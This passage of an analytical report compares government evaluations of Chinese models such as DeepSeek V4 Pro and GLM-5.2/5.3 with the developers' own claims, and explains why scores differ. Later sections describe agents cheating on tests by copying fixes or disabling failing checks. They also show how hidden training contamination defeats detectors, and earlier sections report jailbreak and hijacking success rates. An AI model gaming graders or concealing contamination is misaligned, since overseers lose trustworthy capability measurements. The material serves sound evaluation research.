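CAISI's earlier work offers only a partial check. Five months before, CAISI (2025) had published results on eight benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. Four of the eight reappeared in the DeepSeek table, and the three that hurt DeepSeek were not among them. The change may have an innocent explanation, since testers have to replace old benchmarks as models get better at them. CAISI also kept CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench for its next report in July. Committing to a set of tests in advance stops a tester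 from dropping inconvenient results, but it can't make the set representative, because someone still has to choose the tests and decide how much each should count.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller on public leaderboards. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

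A 9% gap and an eight-month lag can both be right, since one is a difference in scores and the other a difference in time. The size of the score gap also depends on which benchmarks are included. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the first six benchmarks and 35 points on the last three. The first six are more relevant to someone who wants a model to answer science questions, and PortBench is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to rewrite old software.

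The cost comparison is easier to criticise, because it uses a single American model. CAISI began with the available American models and removed any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared what each model cost on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because the method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

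Removing every model with a high price per token excludes the comparisons in which DeepSeek would have saved a customer the most. In its cyber tests, UK AISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of Opus 4.5, which V4 Pro had matched on the narrow tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. The British figure covers only hacking and uses July prices, when DeepSeek seems to have been charging less than in May. Even so, "cheaper on five of seven benchmarks" compares V4 Pro with one small, cheap rival, and a buyer choosing between V4 Pro and a large American model would learn little from it.

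CAISI's choice of reference model made DeepSeek's savings look modest, but it still concluded that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability. The agency listed this among its three key findings, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to discredit a Chinese product.

### GLM-5.2: a narrower claim than it seems

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and published it on 17 July, according to NIST. Z.ai had described its model as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

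Put like that, the two verdicts sound further apart than they are. Z.ai was writing about coding, whereas CAISI's overall score also covers cyber skills, science and mathematics. The fair comparison is on software, and there Z.ai's claim does badly:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 19.0 points | 3.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 11.8 points | 4.7 |

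Both gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. Some gap was expected, since Z.ai placed its model below Opus 4.8. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. GLM-5.2 also fell behind on the public benchmark, so Z.ai can't attribute the whole difference to a test that nobody else can see.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond and two of the three mathematics tests, and lower on the third and on FrontierScience. Coding, where Z.ai had compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's best model, was one of the subjects in which CAISI found it furthest behind.

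CAISI and Z.ai agree on a good deal. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out, if coding includes both software engineering and cyber tasks. On PortBench alone, it scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores when checking its set-up. As with DeepSeek, CAISI's tests supported the developer's individual scores but not its claim about how the model ranked overall.

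For three of the subjects in CAISI's report, no comparison is possible because Z.ai had published nothing. These were cyber capability, the security of agents and safeguards. CAISI's own results in these subjects were as follows:

- In cyber capability, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 and clearly behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.
- None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.
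- It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI set it to work as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did.

Some of these results are good for Z.ai, so its silence does not suggest that it was hiding poor scores. Coding scores help to sell a model, and a developer may not have run the other tests. A government can add more by testing these subjects than by rerunning mathematics problems, because the developer has given buyers no figures for these subjects.

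Other companies can fill the same gap, but they have their own interests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The findings may well be right, but the study comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer.

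### GLM-5.3: a government score above the developer's

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and this time published cyber results, including one for ExploitBench. That benchmark has 41 tasks, all using known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and a model can earn up to 16 points on each. The new model immediately drew attention for its hacking ability, and Z.ai accepted that it couldn't control how people used the model once it released the parameters, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

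Two governments then tested it. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October. A Japanese news report on that test, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), gives GLM-5.3's average score as about 8.70 from Z.ai, about 9.8 from CAISI and 8.34 from the Japanese institute.

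One government scored the model higher than its developer, Z.ai, had, and the other scored it slightly lower. CAISI tried each task three times and kept the best result, while the Japanese institute tried each task once. Z.ai also seems to have pooled three runs, though with a different scaffold. Given those differences, the three scores are close, and they provide no evidence that Z.ai exaggerated.

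The Japanese score would have been much lower if the institute had not changed its set-up. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, well below the 2.80 that the older GLM-5.2 scored under the same conditions. Staff found this odd and read the logs. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that submits an attack for scoring, so anything it had built earned nothing. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether the model could see its earlier reasoning at the next step, and ran both Z.ai models again. GLM-5.3 rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2 to 3.37.

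If the institute had published the first result, it would have reported a score about 14 times lower than the developer's, and a reader might have concluded that Z.ai had made its number up. In such a case, the developer's published score can help a government catch its own mistakes. On a private test, nobody outside has a score to compare, so a government that gets 0.61 has to notice from the logs alone that something went wrong.

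The earlier Japanese result for GLM-5.2 had been public for four weeks by then. On 2 October, the institute had used that score of 2.80 to argue that advanced attack-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The corrected score was a fifth higher, and the newer model scored well above Claude Opus 4.8's 5.22. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which mattered most.

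After the correction, the two governments' results can be compared for three models. As percentages of the maximum score, they are:

| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | About 61% (best of three tries) | 52% (one try) |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 33% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the scores differ by up to 9 points. On this benchmark, GLM-5.3's score differed more between two government testers than between Z.ai, its developer (54%), and the Japanese institute (52%). Differences of this size are too common to be evidence of dishonesty.

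### The 2025 assessments

CAISI's first two public assessments of Chinese models are less useful here because CAISI published comparisons with American rivals, not with the developers' own claims. In the first, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

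The largest differences were in security, which developers publish less about. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow hijackers' instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI also reported that one American model could match V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average. By the following May, it had found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks, so findings about cost can go out of date within months.

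The government had some of these results long before it published them. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that the centre had tested R1 within a week of its January 2025 release, and that the Commerce Department then held the results for months. For most of 2025, the public had no official figures to compare with DeepSeek's own.

The second assessment, from December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models. The scores show that how far behind depended on the task:

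| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
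| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.0% |

Kimi was half a point behind GPT-5 on general knowledge and more than 33 points behind on Cybench. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed much the same pattern five months later, with small gaps on short-answer questions and large ones on hacking. A developer could therefore publish accurate scores for only knowledge and mathematics and claim to match the best American models.

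The largest improvement in CAISI's table is on a cyber test, CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi did not improve on the other cyber test. In its summary, CAISI describes Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. Government summaries simplify results too, so the scores are a better guide.

### American developers' models

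A similar comparison for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would show whether Chinese developers are unusual, but CAISI hasn't published one. Almost every assessment of a named model on NIST's list of the centre's publications, which runs to late 2026, is of a Chinese model. The exception is the centre's joint pre-release testing with Britain in late 2024, which covered models that are long out of date. Most of the centre's 40 or more evaluations are not public.

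The imbalance comes partly from CAISI's instructions. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as CAISI explained in its first DeepSeek report. But it works with American companies as a testing partner under voluntary agreements.

CAISI's reports include scores for American models as a comparison for the Chinese ones. Anthropic and OpenAI often publish results on the same public benchmarks, so a reader could compare their scores with CAISI's. The comparison would need some care, because CAISI switched off external safeguards when it tested the capabilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and its SWE-Bench Verified scores are low for American models as well. If CAISI scores every model lower on that benchmark, a score below the developer's own isn't evidence of anything specific to a Chinese company.

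The British record has the opposite bias. Until 2026, according to Just Security, everything UK AISI had published on particular systems concerned American ones. Many of the institute's results usually can't be compared with developers' own, because they come from its own cyber tasks and simulated networks, for which developers have no matching scores. They can show that one model is better than another, but not whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's published percentages are accurate.

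Government and developer findings agree more loosely on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, though GPT-5.5 did better on the hacking puzzles. Both governments' results support Anthropic's claim that the model is unusually good at building attacks, but they don't show whether it was the first to do so on its own or confirm any score that Anthropic published.

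Developers also release system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and can quote a government tester. Such a quotation would be weaker evidence than the tester's own report, because the developer decides what to quote. A reader would need the government's full results, including the tests on which the model did badly.

These comparisons don't show that Chinese developers exaggerate more than American ones. CAISI has shown that DeepSeek's and Z.ai's overall claims were too generous on its tests, but it has not published the same check on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose claims might be just as overstated.

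## Why do the two sets of results differ?

A government and a developer can get different results because they use different benchmarks, run the same benchmark under different conditions, or put different amounts of effort into getting the model to perform at its best. Chance can also raise or lower a score by a few points. Developers could misreport their scores, but CAISI's checks have found no sign of this so far. Training on leaked questions is a separate problem, which the next section covers.

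### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can give a flattering picture of its model without publishing a single false number. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company that makes Wren, runs Wren and its rival Heron on six benchmarks and announces the results of three:

| Benchmark | Wren | Heron | Did Alder publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90% | 88% | Yes |
| School mathematics | 95% | 94% | Yes |
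| General knowledge | 87% | 87% | Yes |
| Software repair | 62% | 75% | No |
| Hacking puzzles | 30% | 48% | No |
| Long office tasks | 41% | 53% | No |

Wren averages 90.7% on the three published benchmarks and Heron averages 89.7%, so Alder can truthfully announce that its model does slightly better. But on all six benchmarks, Wren averages 67.5% and Heron 74.2%. Alder's staff may not have meant to deceive anyone, since they may think of Wren mainly as a model for answering questions.

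Choosing which results to publish can also make a model appear better by chance. Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between them on each of ten tests has a standard error of 2.5 points. If a developer publishes only the five tests on which its own model did best relative to the other, that model will appear to lead by almost 2 points on average. This effect is far too small to explain GPT-5.5's average lead of 35 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the three benchmarks that DeepSeek left out. Selection has an effect that large only when a model is much weaker on the missing tests.

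Developers also choose which rivals to include and where to get their scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 cases, the developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and in only 8 did they rerun the rival models under one set-up. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run the other model. But a copied score may come from a test with a different prompt or budget, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models.

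Readers can detect selection by listing the benchmarks that rivals or the same developer's earlier announcements included and this announcement does not, but someone then has to run them. Independent testers also select benchmarks, so their results need the same scrutiny. Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, divides the main index in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* equally between knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. The index has no category for cyber skills, which made up a fifth of CAISI's overall score in May. A model that is poor at hacking would therefore look better on the company's index than on CAISI's scale, even if both testers worked carefully.

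### Reproducing the developers' scores

CAISI's reruns are the best evidence that developers' choice of which tests to report explains more of the gap than misreporting does. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond, as well as Z.ai's on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. If either company had made up its scores, CAISI should have got lower ones on the same questions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell furthest behind on tests missing from the company's report, as one would expect if DeepSeek had published accurate scores for a favourable set of tests.

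However, these checks cover only one score from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai, all on tests where the model just answers questions, so they are not an audit of either company. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a rerun could easily miss an exaggeration of a point or two. CAISI has not reported a similar check of either company's scores on agent benchmarks, which depend much more on the set-up.

Selection is also a weaker explanation for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro, because GLM-5.2 fell well behind Opus 4.8 even on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark. Z.ai may have based its coding claim on other tests or run its tests under conditions that suited its model better.

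### How much can the set-up change a score?

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, divide a test into five stages: assembling the questions, writing the prompt, generating the answers, scoring them and combining the scores. A change at any stage can alter the score of a model that has not changed. The researchers ran 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in all, and measured what happened when they varied the set-up:

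| What changed | Models affected | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that tells the software to stop the model | 1 | 85.9 | – |
| Limit on the length of an answer | 1 | 81 | – |
| Method of finding the answer in the model's text | 8 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Scoring the model's probabilities or its written answer | 8 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Type of prompt | 10 | 40 | 7 |

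The median effects are a few points, and most of the largest come from faults. In the worst case, the software for one benchmark stopped every model at its first line break. The open-weight model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software cut it off before it answered. Letting it finish, and then removing the reasoning before scoring, raised its score by 85.9 points. When two testers get very different scores on the same questions, a fault like this is a more likely explanation than dishonesty.

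Small effects can still change a model's rank when scores are close. When Berriche and colleagues applied common settings to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. They do not present their settings as the only correct ones, and other subjects may be less sensitive to settings than cybersecurity.

### Prompts, scaffolds and budgets

The choice of prompt can change a model's score. In CAISI's own tests of GLM-5.2, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The published prompt asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a statement of its confidence. CAISI does not explain why the prompt helped, but the fixed format may have made the answers easier to grade. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 was no more than 1.4 points behind GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics benchmarks, so changing the prompt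 could affect the score several times more than switching between these two models. Testers can check for this effect by running a sample of the same questions with and without the supplied prompt, then seeing whether the difference comes from wrong answers or badly formatted ones.

Scaffolds are harder to compare because they differ in many ways at once. CAISI attributes its low scores on SWE-Bench Verified to its system prompt, scaffold and token budget, but doesn't say how large the effect is or how much each contributes. An older case gives some idea of how much evaluation software can change a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the evaluation software differed. The only sure way to measure the scaffold's effect is to run the same model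 in both scaffolds with the same budget.

A small token budget lowers a score by stopping an agent that was still making progress. UK AISI limits its narrow cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what leading models can do. The limit may matter less when the aim is to compare models. In its study of open-weight models, UK AISI also tested with 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of 96 tasks, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models.

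Evaluators can use logs to estimate how much a higher token limit could help. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and 12 of its 30 failures ended at the token limit. If the agent would have worked the same way with more tokens, a higher limit could raise its score from 70% to 82% at most, because the other 18 failures had some other cause.

### Precision and hosting

Compressing a model's parameters rounds them, which can change the words the model chooses. CAISI checked the 8-bit GLM-5.2 and found little sign of harm, but both tests had short answers, and small errors have more chances to build up when an agent works through hundreds of steps.

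Results can also depend on which company runs the model. According to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, different providers may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities". They may compress it, reduce the amount of text it can hold or format its input incorrectly. UK AISI did not use DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own services for its tests, so its copies could in principle have behaved differently from the ones those companies tested. A tester can check for such differences by sending the same questions to both services, or to the 8-bit and 16-bit versions on the same machine.

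### Attempts

Keeping the best of several attempts raises the score of an inconsistent model, but not the score of a model that always solves the same tasks. Knowing how many attempts each evaluation allowed is therefore not enough to adjust their scores for comparison.

Different numbers of attempts probably explain part of the gap between CAISI's and Japan's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3. Repeating a test doesn't have to raise the score. Artificial Analysis runs several of its tests three or five times but reports the chance of success in a single attempt, so the extra runs only make its estimate more precise. Anyone with the result of each attempt can calculate both the single-attempt score and the best-of-several score, and see how much of a gap the scoring explains.

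### Safeguards

Testers normally count a refusal as a failure, so safeguards can lower a capability score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filters block a quarter of the tasks regardless of difficulty. A government that tests the model without filters will report 60%, while a developer that tests its public product, with filters on, will report 45%.

CAISI switched off the American models' external filters for its capability tests in July, but has not published scores for the same tests with the filters on, so the size of the filters' effect on scores is unknown. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The institute got past these refusals by retrying the tasks a few times, which a tester using only one attempt could not have done.

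The remedy is to report refusals separately from failed attempts. On ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals can't explain any low score it got on those tasks.

### Different tests with the same name

Two testers may also report scores on the same benchmark but use different questions or scoring rules. FrontierScience contains short-answer problems from science olympiads and open-ended research problems, but CAISI used only the olympiad problems in its July report. Its score would not be directly comparable with that of a developer that used both. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averages the scores for all tasks, which differs from the official scoring method.

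Readers can easily miss differences in the questions or scoring formula because published tables usually show only the benchmark's name. These differences are among the simplest to check if both testers publish their question lists and formulas.

### Does a government tester get the model's best work?

A developer's staff have worked with their model throughout its development and may have built tools for it, while an outside tester may have only a few weeks and a general-purpose scaffold. A government can therefore easily fail to elicit a model's full capabilities and so understate them.

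There is good evidence that this happens. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, and the Japanese institute's faulty first run of GLM-5.3 is a more extreme example. Staff noticed that error because the score was implausibly low, and they might have missed a smaller one.

Other evidence suggests that governments often do reasonably well at elicitation. CAISI follows the developer's recommended settings, and its score for GLM-5.3 was higher than Z.ai's own. Governments may even have the advantage in dangerous subjects, since they can draw on specialists from other agencies and test versions with fewer safeguards. A developer can also take elicitation too far by tuning its prompts on the same questions it uses for the final score.

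Poor elicitation might explain part of DeepSeek's low scores on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, which require an agent. It is less likely to explain the 33-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI also used the same general scaffold for the American models, so it may have understated their abilities too. The British tests add some independent support for CAISI's results, because UK AISI used its own tasks and still found V4 Pro about five months behind in narrow cyber skills.

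A direct test for an elicitation gap is to give the government testers the developer's scaffold and prompts, then measure how much the score rises on questions that neither side used for tuning. If the score hardly rises, poor elicitation did not cause the difference between the results.

### Official testers also disagree with one another

Government institutes can get different results even when they work together, as happened in the international network's joint test of Llama 3.1 405B. The network's later exercise covered agents, where testers' methods can differ in more ways because they also have to choose tools, scaffolds and budgets.

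CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect and tuned the scaffold to match the official version closely. Even so, CAISI's July score for GLM-5.2 was almost three points lower than the one in its joint assessment with UK AISI, and its scores differed from the Japanese institute's by up to 9 points.

Such comparisons are rarely possible, even in larger collections of results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, covering 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported a score. Just 180 pairs had scores from both the developer and an outsider.

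Where several parties had reported scores, 7.2% of pairs differed by more than 5%. But in 181 groups of results where different organisations had reported the same metric, the share was 51.9%. These figures are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate of how often results disagree in AI testing as a whole. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. A score of 70% on a 100-question test, for example, has a standard error of 4.6 points. The study also doesn't report whether developers' scores tended to be higher, so it can't show that developers inflate their results.

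The study provides stronger evidence about missing information. For the 180 pairs with both kinds of result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database didn't capture. Results reported only by the developer were much more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). This matters because scaffolds and budgets strongly influence agents' scores.

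### Making results reproducible

UK AISI has tried to reduce these differences by sharing software. Alongside its Inspect framework, it offers Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made versions of public benchmarks. According to UK AISI, the collection includes most of the benchmarks leading developers commonly report. Two testers who use the same version of this code will at least ask the same questions and score the answers the same way.

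Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, describe eight months of maintaining more than 70 evaluations that outside contributors wrote for the collection. They developed quality checks to make results reproducible, and statistical methods for deciding how often to repeat a test and how to compare models. But everyone who uses the shared code will repeat any mistake that the checks miss.

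The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies, works on how test results are recorded rather than on the tests themselves. Its Every Eval Ever project has a standard format for recording who ran a test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file stores the model's answer to each question. A program from the project converts logs from Inspect, the British testing software, into this format, so Inspect users can contribute results without retyping them.

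By May 2026, the project's database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues keep conflicting results, such as the two scores for LLaMA 65B, side by side so that users can look for why they differ. The coalition's Evaluation Cards flag missing settings and conflicting scores.

These tools can't recover a setting that nobody recorded. The format requires only a few fields and lets contributors leave out what they don't know, so that it can include as many existing results as possible. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, 93.9% of results lacked the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The database shows which settings are missing, but the developers and testers have to supply them.

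### How to find the cause of a gap

The cheapest checks should come first, since many gaps disappear before anyone has to run a model again. A tester can proceed like this:

1. Confirm that both scores are for the same model version, with the same safeguards, and for the same questions.
2. Compare the gap with its standard error. If chance could easily explain it, run more questions or repeats before looking for another cause.
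3. Separate the benchmarks that both sides ran from those that only one side ran. If the scores agree on the shared benchmarks and the disagreement is about the overall ranking, the cause is the choice or weighting of tests.
4. Score the stored answers again with the other side's rules. The answers stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the scoring.
5. Read the logs, counting empty answers, refusals, runs that hit the budget and tools that the model never used.
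6. Rerun the test with the developer's full set-up. If this reproduces the developer's score, change one setting at a time to find out which ones matter.

Alder's original claim about Wren shows how the last step works. Alder reported 84% on its 200 programming problems, and the government institute measured 71%. The gap of 13 points is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the institute now adds parts of Alder's set-up to its own:

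| Set-up | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own | 142 | 71% |
| With Alder's scaffold | 156 | 78% |
| With Alder's scaffold and prompt | 158 | 79% |
| With Alder's scaffold and prompt, keeping the best of three attempts | 168 | 84% |

The scaffold accounts for 7 points, the prompt for 1 and the extra attempts for 5. These figures depend on the order in which the changes are made, because a better scaffold may solve some of the problems that extra attempts would have solved. The institute should therefore also test each change separately. If it had reached only 79% with Alder's complete set-up, it would need Alder's logs to find out which problems the company had counted as solved. Without them, it could report only that it had failed to reproduce the score.

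## What if the model has seen the test or finds a way around it?

A model can score well without having the ability the tester wants to measure. Training contamination means the model was trained on the test's questions or answers. Solution contamination means that, during the test, the model finds information about the answer that it was not meant to have. Grader gaming means the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

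Suppose Alder's model Wren has to repair a bug in a public program. If the original repair was in its training text, Wren may reproduce it from memory. If Wren has internet access, it may download a newer version of the program and copy the repair. It could also disable the check that fails because of the bug. Each of these could earn full marks. Private questions help against memorization, isolation from the internet helps against copying, and better scoring helps against disabled checks.

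*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a December 2025 CAISI review by Hamin and Edelman, calls the second and third kinds of behaviour cheating. Its definition depends on what the evaluator intended to measure, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it has done anything wrong.

### Detecting training contamination

The simplest check is to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones of the same kind. The institute that tested Wren measured 71% on 200 public problems and 62% on 100 private ones. The 9-point gap has a standard error of 5.8 points, so chance could explain it. The private problems could also be harder.

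A real comparison shows a much larger drop. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company worried that exposure to old software flaws had affected its results on ExploitBench, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026:

| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination may not explain all of this. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI describes the new scores as rates of full success (running any code the attacker likes), whereas the original benchmark gives partial credit. The comparison still shows that a perfect score on the old version is a poor guide to how often Astra can exploit a recent flaw.

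Testers can avoid some of these problems by rewording questions, changing only names, numbers or irrelevant details and keeping the reasoning the same. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, recommend choosing the changes before scoring and reporting the scores on both the original and reworded versions, with their uncertainty. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that the model relied on a familiar pattern. A model that trained on many rewordings could still pass. In a 2023 experiment that they cite, a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 after training on rephrased test questions that text-matching filters had missed.

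Testers can also ask a model to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested this way could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, because some of the automatic checks require details that the task description leaves out. Reciting a fix is strong evidence that a model has seen it, but a model that can't recite the fix may still have learned from it.

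OpenAI published this in February 2026, and CAISI was still using the benchmark in July. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified than on the private PortBench. Contamination could explain this, but so could a real difference between repairing software and rewriting it.

Statistical methods look for subtler traces. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text that it trained on, and the methods try to detect this across a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models. In one experiment, they used four sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, and samples of 2,000 documents, which is closer to the size of a benchmark. Each method gave 32 verdicts:

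- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect text with similar text that the model can't have seen. It was right 28 times.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write the comparison text. It was right 12 times, probably because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good imitator.
- CoDeC shows the model another example from the same dataset first. The example usually helps if the dataset is unfamiliar and helps less if the model already knows it. CoDeC judged that the models had trained on all 32 samples, so it was right 16 times.

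Across all the experiments, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. Even the best method needs unseen questions that closely resemble the suspect ones, and it can raise a false alarm if the two sets differ in style.

Contamination is harder to detect when a developer wants to hide it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks, with answers from a stronger model. This raised the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 8.8 points on average. They then measured ten detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a question the model has seen as more suspicious than one it hasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best method scored 0.89, and several others scored about 0.73.

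The researchers next trained the model briefly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Most of the detection methods became less accurate, but the model still scored about 5 points higher than one whose training was never contaminated. When the team instead contaminated an advanced reasoning model as the last step of its training, most methods did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it hadn't seen, so the ones it had seen no longer stood out.

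A clean result from these methods is therefore poor evidence that a score is genuine. Many of the methods also need the model's word probabilities, which an agency can read from an open-weight model on its own machines but may not get from a closed one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that detection can only find past contamination, since a benchmark that is clean today may be in the next collection of training text.

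### CAISI's review of its own logs

Solution contamination and grader gaming are easier to investigate, because the evidence is usually in the record of the test. In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its earlier agent evaluations for both. It had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewers received each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and the intended solution. Each rated its confidence that the transcript showed cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every reported success.

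| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent did | Successes due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
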